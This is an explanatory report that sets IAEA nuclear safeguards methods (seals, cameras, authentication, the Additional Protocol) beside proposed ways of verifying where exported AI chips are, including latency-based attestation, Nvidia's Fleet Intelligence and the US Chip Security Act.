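In the store of 200 plutonium cans, an inspector who measures 88 has a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty can if a thief has emptied four. She finds nothing wrong, closes the only door and seals it. A year later the seal is intact, so she can conclude that the cans are as she left them without measuring 88 of them again. But her confidence in the contents is no higher than it was on the day she sealed the door, because her sample may have missed empty cans that are still inside.

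A seal supports an earlier measurement but cannot replace one. If an inspector seals a container on the operator's word, she can later tell that nobody has opened it, but not what is inside. The IAEA does sometimes seal material before measuring it, to "freeze" it until an inspector can return with the right instrument. It also seals its own equipment and samples, and uses seals during inventory checks so that an operator can't present the same can twice.

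### Types of seal and how inspectors check them

The IAEA divides seals into passive and active types. A passive seal has no electronics to monitor it and works only once. The classic version is a small metal cap that closes over the two ends of a wire. Each cap has a number on the outside and its own pattern of marks inside, which staff photograph before an inspector uses it. To check the seal, the inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photographs. A forger would have to reproduce the marks as well as the number. Inspectors can verify some newer passive seals on the spot with an electronic reader.

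An active seal contains a battery and a circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre. Opening the loop interrupts the light, and the seal logs the time of each opening and closing. The seal is reusable, and an inspector can read its log at the plant or, where the State agrees, remotely. The log is useful when an operator has to open a container between visits, because the inspector can compare the recorded times with the operator's account. A passive seal would show only that somebody had opened the container.

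According to the IAEA, inspectors have to examine the container, the way the seal is attached and the seal itself before they can rely on the seal. Otherwise, they could miss a thief who opened the container by unscrewing its hinges and left the seal intact. Some containers are hard to examine on every side. A spent-fuel cask can weigh over 100 tonnes, so inspectors may use another seal to attach it to an immovable object. If that seal is intact, nobody has lifted the cask, and inspectors don't have to look underneath.

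A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because workers sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. When that happens, the State has to tell the IAEA by the fastest means available. Inspectors then measure the material again to determine whether any is missing.

AI accelerators could travel in sealed crates from the factory to the data centre, with inspectors or auditors reading the serial numbers at both ends. Seals would be less practical on running servers, because technicians need to open the servers for repairs. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, one repair per server a year would mean three or four openings a day. An active seal on the hall door, or a camera at the loading dock, would create less work than a seal on each server.

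### Cameras and sensors that work alone

A surveillance camera takes pictures at set intervals or when something moves, and IAEA staff use software to pick out the pictures that need a closer look. The interval has to be shorter than the time it takes to remove an item. Moving a loaded spent-fuel cask takes hours, so a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes would record it many times. Two people might slide a server out of a rack and wheel it away in five minutes, so the same camera would have only an even chance of recording them.

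The IAEA also installs instruments that measure continuously without an inspector present. At power reactors that refuel while running, it can place radiation detectors near the core to register each fuel bundle that comes out. Other detectors count the bundles as they arrive at the storage pool. If eight bundles leave the core and seven reach the pool, the IAEA can ask what happened to the eighth on that date. Similar detectors at doorways register nuclear material passing through.

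At research reactors, the IAEA can calculate power from the cooling water. If 200 kilograms of water pass through each second and warm by 12 degrees, the reactor is producing about 200 × 4.18 × 12, or 10,000 kilowatts. An operator who had declared 5,000 would have to explain the difference, because the reactor could have been making undeclared plutonium. An electricity meter could similarly show that a data centre's chips had been used more heavily than the owner declared, but not what they had been used for.

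In some plants, software compares the events an operator declares with instrument records in near real time. If the two match, the system clears the operator to take a step that is hard to undo, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. A data centre could use the same arrangement for scrapping chips. The owner would file the serial numbers, and the recycler would not crush the chips until the authority had matched the numbers to the register.

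### Is the device working, and did it send this?

If a sensor reports nothing, either nothing has happened or the sensor has failed. The IAEA tells these apart with state-of-health data, its term for regular messages about battery level, malfunctions and signs of tampering. These messages have to arrive often enough for staff to act in time. If inspectors aim to detect a loss within one month, learning after six weeks that a camera has not been working is too late.

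Authentication assures the IAEA that data came from a particular device and that nobody has changed them. The device combines each message with a secret key to produce a short code, which no longer matches if anyone alters even one pixel of a picture. This protects the IAEA against an operator who might substitute old pictures. Encryption scrambles the data so that only authorised IAEA staff can read them, which keeps the operator's competitors from seeing the plant. If data are authenticated but not encrypted, the operator can read everything that leaves the building but cannot change it undetected. Companies that worry about what their chips report to outsiders might prefer this arrangement.

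Authentication protects data only after the device has recorded them. If someone hangs a photograph in front of a camera, the camera will sign the image it records. The IAEA therefore puts equipment in tamper-indicating housings, and inspectors still examine it in person.

### Two devices that fail in different ways

The IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures at once where it would be difficult to measure the material again. It does this for spent fuel in welded casks, for example, so that inspectors don't have to cut a cask open because one seal battery has died.

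How much a second device helps depends on whether the two fail independently. If each has a 1 per cent chance of missing an intrusion and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it once in 10,000 attempts. If one power cut disables both, the second device adds almost nothing against a thief who can cut the power. A seal and a camera make a better pair than two cameras on the same circuit, because a seal still works when the power is out.

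Two signed messages from the same AI chip should count as one check, even if their contents differ, because both depend on the same key. An independent second check might be a camera at the loading dock, a seal on the data hall, or an auditor who opens a randomly chosen server.

### When the operator shares the equipment

The IAEA sometimes uses equipment jointly with a State, a regional authority such as the European Commission, or the plant operator. This saves money and space but could leave the Agency depending on the party it is checking. The IAEA sets conditions for such equipment.

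The IAEA first validates a device, confirming that the design works safely and as intended. It then decides whether to authorise the device for safeguards, based partly on a vulnerability assessment in which IAEA staff, outside experts or both look for ways to defeat it. For shared equipment, the authorisation covers the specific joint use. The parties also sign documents that set out who does what and what extra measures will keep the IAEA's conclusions independent. If somebody compromises a security-critical part, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the device's data or use them for its conclusions.

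On-chip attestation starts out less independent than a shared camera. The manufacturer that installed the secret key may also run the server that checks the chip's replies, and the owner controls the building, the power and the network. A public authority relying on the result has supplied none of the equipment. The manufacturer may also lose customers if the checks find a problem.

An authority could adopt several of the IAEA's conditions. It could run its own checking server, keep its own copy of the information needed to verify signatures, and pay outside experts to attack the system before relying on it. It would also need a plan for security flaws, because a flaw in one chip design could undermine the evidence from every chip of that model at once, whereas a thief has to defeat IAEA seals one at a time. The authority would then need enough inspectors to check a sample of the chips by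 hand until the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

### How on-chip attestation works

On-chip attestation uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, which does not reveal the secret one. Attestation has five steps.

1. During manufacture, the chip receives its secret key. The manufacturer records the matching public key in a certificate, which it signs with a key of its own.
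2. A verifier who wants to check the chip sends it a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip adds information about its own state, such as a digital fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware), signs all of this together with the random number, and sends it back.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the random number. She compares the fingerprint with the value the manufacturer published for approved firmware, and makes sure that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the certificate.
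5. She looks up the chip's identity in the register to see who declared it and where.

The owner cannot record a good reply in January and play it back in June, because the January reply would contain the wrong random number.

The fifth step links the attestation to the ownership record. Without this link, the verifier learns that a genuine chip is running somewhere but has no declaration to check.

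| Result | Possible explanations | What the authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reply, chip on the holder's list | The record is right, or the chip belongs to someone else who leaves it in this holder's care | Include it in the normal random sample for inspection |
| Valid reply, chip on nobody's list | An unrecorded delivery, or a holder who never filed | Ask the manufacturer who bought it |
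| Valid reply, chip on another holder's list | An unreported resale, or a clerical error | Ask both companies for transfer records |
| Valid reply, unexpected firmware | An old version, or somebody has altered it | Ask for an update, then repeat the check |
| No reply | Switched off, in storage, broken, disconnected or diverted | Set a deadline, then ask to see the chip |

The last row will usually apply most often. If 99.9 per cent of chips answer each check, 20,000 chips in a register of 20 million will fail to answer every time. An authority needs a rule for how long a chip can go without answering before somebody investigates, and the owner should be able to report repairs in advance. Newly shipped chips also need a deadline for their first reply. Otherwise a smuggler could send them on to another country without ever switching them on at the declared address, and nothing in the register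 would contradict the declaration.

Remote checks have an advantage over visits because a daily challenge costs very little and could reveal within a day that a chip had stopped answering. But two good replies on consecutive days can't replace a seal, because nobody knows what happened to the chip between them. A signed log inside the chip, recording every time somebody cut its power, would be closer to an active seal.

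### Judging location from delay

A signature contains no reliable information about place. A verifier can add some by timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance in km = 200 × (round trip in ms ÷ 2)

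A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds therefore came from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the verifier's server is in Singapore, the reply cannot have come from mainland China, because even the southern end of Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

| Round trip | Farthest point by fibre | Farthest point by radio or laser through air | From Singapore, could the chip be in mainland China? |
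|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes, in the south |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km | Yes, including Beijing |

The third column gives the stricter limit, because light travels about 50% faster through air than through glass. Few owners would build a link through air to hide a chip, but a government might.

These distances are maximums. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is usually much closer than 1,000 kilometres. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, since a congested network also slows replies. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and narrow the chip's location to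 the area where the circles overlap.

The chip's signing time causes more trouble. Suppose signing usually takes 20 milliseconds and the verifier subtracts that from the measured time. If a particular chip signs in 12, the signal can spend the other 8 milliseconds travelling, and the chip could be 800 kilometres farther away than the verifier thinks. One remedy is to leave signing out of the timed part. The chip first commits to a secret number, then answers the timed challenge with a quick combination of that number and the challenge, and signs the whole exchange afterwards.

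The method is also less useful near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply took less than about 1.4 milliseconds. No practical timing test could distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen. The verifier also has to be sure where her own servers are. If the owner of the chips can move or control one of them, she can't rely on the circle calculated from that server.

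A successful test shows that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance of a server at a certain time. It doesn't show who owns the chip, because one company can sell a cluster to another without moving the machines or changing the replies. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in Shanghai can rent an accelerator in Malaysia over the internet. If the chip is off, the verifier learns nothing about where it is. Avellar notes that this leaves a gap during shipping and storage, before the chips are installed. Sealed crates and matched delivery records would cover that gap better than software.

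### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The most widely used tool of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), owners install a small open-source program on each server to read data about the accelerators, without changing anything, and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. The software supports Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations. For an H100, the service therefore relies on data that the owner's server has passed on.

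On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a wider set of export-control measures, including a requirement that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence. The purpose, as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

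The company says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. If each processor counted as one H100, 100,000 processors would be 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 2.5 per cent if each counted as five.

Nvidia has not disclosed some important details of its location-tracking requirement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location from server data and communication delays, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location during an audit, or when the requirement starts. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no penalties. The requirement also covers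 only neoclouds, so it might not apply to a front company that claimed to be buying servers for its own use, as prosecutors allege happened in the Supermicro case.

By the IAEA's standards for shared equipment, Fleet Intelligence would give an inspector useful information, but the inspector could not yet rely on it. Outsiders can read the program's open-source code, which is an advantage over a closed system, but this does not prove that a particular server is running the same code. Nvidia also operates the service that receives the data. BIS could narrow this gap by sending its own challenges to a random sample of the newer chips and comparing the answers with Nvidia's.

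### Sending inspectors or asking the chips

Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of keeping track of AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In the first, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips do not leave. In the second, chips attest to their own location through the time they take to answer servers around the world.

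| | Physical inspection | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|
| When it could start | Immediately | Probably after better protection against tampering |
| Access to the data centre | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| What the verifier learns about the site | The building, the layout and the number of chips | Possibly only the general location |
| Which chips it can cover | Any that inspectors can reach | New chips, or old ones with an added processor |
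| What the supply chain must guarantee | That nobody smuggles chips away before inspectors see them | That chips leave the factory with the right mechanism, well protected |

They identify the chip's secret key as the main weakness of the remote approach, because anyone with physical access who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

Their comparison assumes an agreement between governments, with a well-funded State as the possible cheat. They are right to prefer inspectors for now against that opponent. Export control mostly deals with resellers and front companies, which have less money and time. A mechanism that a national laboratory could defeat may still stop many of them, and Avellar argues for this reason that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive.

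Avellar would use the methods in sequence, with the delay test running all the time as a first alarm. If it produced an anomaly, an auditor would ask for a live video tour, tell the staff where to point the camera, and visit in person if doubts remained. A video tour is cheaper than a flight, but staff can stage it, and AI tools can now produce convincing false footage. The auditor could make faking harder by picking a server during the call, asking the staff to unplug it, and checking that its chip stops answering challenges. The IAEA resolves alarms in much the same order, starting with the record from the device and ending with a new measurement.

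### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some of these checks by law. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

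The latest step came on 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the act into the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet released or passed that bill, although it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. People who described the private negotiations to Eastland said the act had changed very little.

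*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, and chips already abroad appear to be covered only when they move to another country or holder. The final wording may differ.

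The text lists four kinds of mechanism, and they would give the department very different evidence.

| Mechanism in the June text | Nearest equivalent in nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | Inspectors verify the physical inventory |
| Periodic attestations by an approved company that all its chips are accounted for | The operator's own declaration |
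| Timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware | Remote monitoring with equipment from the manufacturer |
| Anything else that Commerce finds gives "significant confidence" | None |

"Attestation" in the second row means a company's statement, not a signature from a chip. The company must be based in the United States, be a subsidiary of a US-based company, or satisfy the department that it is reliable. It must also certify that it keeps secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. This rule may be sensible for a large American cloud provider with its own data centres, but the attestation is still a declaration. If the department accepts it without further checks, the ownership record remains untested.

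The department may choose different mechanisms for different regions and parties. It may also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and require companies to supply the information. Such a record would be the closest thing yet to a national register of exported AI chips, but the text does not require the department to create one. The text also does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a device that disables chips outside a permitted area, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks.

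*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the March 2026 version of the bill with the original. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but her points rest on the bill's wording. The deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. A later assessment of stronger mechanisms moved from one year after enactment to two years, and the department would then have up to two more years to require them, so improvements could take about four years. She also objects to "periodic" audits, since a holder who can predict a visit can prepare for it. IAEA practice supports this objection. The bill would not stop the department from adding random visits at short notice, and the department should add them because the other options depend on equipment or statements from interested parties.

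The text also became weaker between March and June. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but in the June version the rule "may" include one. Without that duty, the department might never learn about the chips that stopped responding, which are the ones it most needs to ask about.

### The case against tracking, and the replies

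Industry groups and some analysts oppose these requirements. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, wrote soon after the bill appeared that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale. He argued that owners could route location signals through proxies or switch them off, and that features that make chips contact an outside server would give attackers a new target. He also argued that the requirements would burden law-abiding companies without stopping smugglers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

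Nvidia is a member of that association. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act. He said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account became easier to believe within three weeks, when Nvidia required its overseas neocloud customers to use location-verification software. It remains largely unclear whether the method would withstand a determined cheat, because Nvidia has published no results from such a test.

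Hoefer's point about proxies holds for simple methods that look up a chip's internet address, but not for a timed challenge. A proxy next to the server can forward the challenge to a distant chip, but it cannot produce the chip's signature, and the extra journey delays the reply. Hoefer is right that owners can switch the checks off. The IAEA has the same problem with cameras and treats lost contact as something to investigate. An authority that did the same would have to accept false alarms, including many at honest companies with unreliable networks.

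The security objection is stronger. A service that holds the identity and position of every advanced chip would be an attractive target for spies and thieves, and software on every server adds something else to defend. A timing test does avoid the most dangerous features, because it needs no satellite receiver and no ability to shut a chip down. An authority could reduce the remaining risk by collecting less. It could check whether a chip is within a permitted region, store the yes-or-no result, and discard the exact timings after any appeal period.

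Hoefer also argues that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. The timing test cannot distinguish between these cases. He would prefer better customer vetting, closer supervision of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. These would work well alongside a location check, which could show that a well-vetted customer's chips had later disappeared.

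Another objection is that foreign competitors could benefit. A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that he voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States already restricts its own exports to China, so those sales are weak evidence of whether buyers elsewhere would switch to avoid a location check.

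The concern is still reasonable, because chip sellers have no common rule like Article III of the NPT, and only American chips would carry the new obligation. The June text lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available without them. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

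## Looking for material and chips that were never declared

Seals, cameras and signed replies protect items that are already on a list. Suppose a company declares 100,000 accelerators and keeps another 20,000 in a building it has never mentioned. An inspector could open every server on the list, find every entry true, and still miss the hidden chips because they have no entry.

Checks on declared items can reveal a hidden stock only if it was taken from the declared stock and left a shortfall. There is no shortfall when a State mines its own uranium and enriches it in a secret plant, or when a company buys smuggled accelerators and never declares them.

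### Iraq, 1991

Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, to check its research reactor fuel, which included highly enriched uranium from France and the Soviet Union. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all the fuel in place.

Iraqi scientists had spent years learning to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Their main method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. Iraq had begun to install an industrial version at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Western intelligence agencies had also failed to recognise what Tarmiya was for.

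After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare its nuclear material, and gave inspectors far wider access than any safeguards agreement allows. Iraq's first declarations left out the enrichment programme. In June, acting on American intelligence, inspectors asked to enter a military site, but soldiers kept them out. The inspectors photographed trucks driving away with parts of the separators while the soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the programme in July.

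*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iraq also planned to divert declared uranium from a safeguarded reactor after the backlash over Kuwait. It dropped the plan only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. The inspectors' count in November had been accurate but did not reveal the plan.

### What the Additional Protocol added

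The IAEA could already ask for a special inspection of an undeclared place, but governments expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first, and North Korea's refusal in 1993 showed how little a request could achieve. The Agency responded to Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme with a reform effort called Programme 93+2, which Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues describe in *IAEA Safeguards* (2019) as the last major evolution of the system. It led to the Model Additional Protocol, IAEA document INFCIRC/540, which the Board of Governors approved in May 1997. Each State decides whether to sign a protocol based on this model. By mid-2025, 138 States with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one in force, according to the IAEA.

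A State with a protocol has to declare much more than nuclear material. It describes every building on the site of a nuclear facility, including offices and workshops. It reports fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, factories that make listed items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and exports of listed equipment. It also declares its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to say what was in the other buildings at Tuwaitha. It could have lied, but its invented use for each building would have had to convince visiting inspectors.

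The lists of factories and equipment date from the 1990s, and Rockwood and colleagues concluded that governments were unlikely to agree to update them. AI hardware changes every year or two, so a chip agreement would need a list that a technical body could amend without renegotiating the treaty.

The Protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which lets them visit places outside the normal inspection routine. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can look around, take samples and use radiation detectors, and the State can cover commercially sensitive equipment. Inspectors choose places selectively or to settle a question, because the Protocol forbids the Agency to verify the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically". As a result, nobody can calculate a detection probability for these visits as they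 can for a random sample of plutonium cans.

Environmental sampling would have been the most useful tool in Iraq. An inspector wipes a bench or door frame with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for single particles on it. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. Around 90 million of them are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural, and around 500 million if it has been enriched to 4 per cent, a difference that a mass spectrometer can detect. An operator who has declared enrichment to 4 per cent must explain a particle enriched to 60 per cent. The explanation may be innocent, since dust travels on second-hand equipment, as it did on centrifuge parts that Iran had imported.

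The IAEA began using satellite images only in the 1990s. According to Baker, analysts look for buildings whose size, location, security and heat fit an enrichment plant. Heat shows up in infrared images, or as a roof where snow doesn't settle. A picture rarely proves what is inside, but inspectors can use it to decide where to ask for access.

Trade records can contradict a State's account. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Syria told the IAEA that one suspicious shipment was meant for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Local newspapers, scientific papers and company websites can also conflict with what a State says.

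For each State, a group of IAEA staff with different specialities compares all this evidence. They check whether the State's research, imports, buildings and uranium fit the programme it has described. They also reassess at set intervals whether the State could build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. If a State trained reprocessing chemists but declared no reprocessing, they would ask why, even if all its declared material were accounted for.

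### Who found the hidden sites

Past discoveries suggest that these tools work less well in practice than in theory. Baker counted four States where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, and found no case in which the Agency's own procedures led it to the site first. The Agency learned of the sites in North Korea, Syria and Iran mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies, while those in Iraq came to light under the Security Council's exceptional powers.

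Almost all of these cases involved States without an Additional Protocol in force, so they are a poor test of the Protocol. Baker also reports no known major failure where the Protocol was in force. That is encouraging, but the count would not include undiscovered secret plants.

Because the Agency relies on intelligence, it also has to check what its informants tell it. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff had found this by comparing the names and letterheads with independent sources. An AI verifier without its own analysts would have to accept or reject such a tip without checking it.

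### Two grades of finding

The IAEA draws its narrower conclusion when it finds no indication that a State diverted declared material. To draw the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, it must also find no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The Agency maintains that it must verify that declarations are complete in every State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but Rockwood and colleagues report that some of its authority to do so has come under renewed challenge. In States without an additional protocol, it has too little access to support the broader conclusion.

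The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board of Governors in June, reports that 75 States received the broader conclusion for 2025, while the Agency was still evaluating 63 others with a protocol in force. Signing a protocol therefore starts an evaluation that can take years.

The Agency may also be unable to draw the broader conclusion about a state for reasons unrelated to suspicion. Russia's invasion has kept inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine declared, so the Agency again could not draw that conclusion for Ukraine. It found no sign of a proliferation concern there and drew the narrower conclusion.

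Both grades of conclusion rest on finding no indications of a violation, which means little unless the search could have found them. For the broader conclusion, the Agency relies on swipe samples, short-notice visits and trade reports. A chip authority that reported "no undeclared chips found" would have to explain how it had searched.

### Which tools carry over to chips

| IAEA tool | Nearest counterpart for chips | State of the counterpart |
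|---|---|---|
| Wider declarations | Reports on data-centre sites, cooling plant and network switches | Proposed |
| Complementary access | Short-notice visits to suspicious buildings | Proposed |
| Swipe samples | None | None |
| Satellite images | Visible-light and heat images of data centres | Researchers use them for large sites |
| Trade data | Makers' shipment files and customs records | Investigators use both |
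| Evaluation of the whole State | Comparing a country's chips, electricity and AI services | Outside estimates only |

The most important difference is that AI chips have no counterpart to environmental swipe samples. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware, Ansari (2026) points out that border detectors would not find chips either, because chips are not radioactive. Ansari treats power monitoring as the analogue of environmental sampling, but the comparison is weak because an electricity bill shows only that something used power.

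Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Training it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which a supermarket could also use. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Large sites are much easier to find because the chips' heat has to go somewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* works out what an outsider could see at three sizes:

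| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

The largest of the three sites needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The real detection limit may be lower, because four is a small sample and intelligence agencies have better images.

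Analysts also need images of the right place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not enough on their own. But researchers often use such publications to decide where to look. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that some sites are too obscure for any news report or database to mention. It adds that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

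Electricity records could help locate some undeclared data centres. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while an office's load falls in the evening. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for an inspectorate to investigate one by one. But cryptocurrency mines, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts.

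Sites below the detection limit will also be able to hold more computing power each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years without using more power. That would be enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations, which needs about 37,000 H100s.

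An owner could also split a cluster among several small buildings. Ansari cites developers who trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project whose sites exchanged results only every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether this method can scale to the largest models. If it can, an owner could replace one site of 10,000 chips with ten sites of 1,000, which would be far harder to find.

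### Disguise and concealment

A government might hide a large data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter for this reason. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter producing 100,000 tonnes a year draws about 160 megawatts, slightly more than the roughly 130 to 150 megawatts needed by a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Inspectors could compare each smelter's electricity use with the metal it sells, much as the IAEA compared South Africa's enrichment records with the enrichment plant's electricity use.

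A State might avoid the public grid by using a naval reactor, since some can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a cluster of this size. Digging an underground hall and bringing in equipment would leave traces, but analysts might not be able to tell the site from a bunker or a mine.

The sea is a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a State could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power cables and cooling would be manageable. Repairs would be the main difficulty, because engineers training large models often have to reseat cables and replace parts by hand. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would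 stop about every half-hour.

Teague and colleagues think satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat of a working underwater site except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to detect. The submarine industry is best placed to make the pressure vessels, and only some 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, and they normally broadcast their positions. Analysts who missed the construction would find the site much harder to detect afterwards, which is an argument for watching continuously instead of searching once when an agreement begins. The three researchers consider disguised factories and underground sites more likely than underwater ones.

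### Following the sales instead of the buildings

Investigators can also start from what manufacturers have sold. Of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work will trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and is enough for about 27 of the 90-day training runs.

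Knowing who owns the chips doesn't mean knowing where they are. Epoch had found the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total, though it had looked only for large sites.

Customs data could help where makers' records end. Ansari describes research that used existing trade statistics to identify countries through which chips may be passing on their way to restricted buyers, and judges this possible now. But the customs heading for integrated circuits covers everything from accelerators to washing machine controllers, and complete servers come under a different heading. A gap like the one between the Malaysian and Chinese server figures therefore proves little on its own.

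Baker suggests monitoring purchases of the other equipment a data centre needs, which would be the closest match to the Protocol's export reports. If a company bought chillers and high-speed network switches for 10,000 accelerators but had declared no data centre, an authority would have reason to ask for access. The switches would probably be the better clue, because chillers are ordinary goods.

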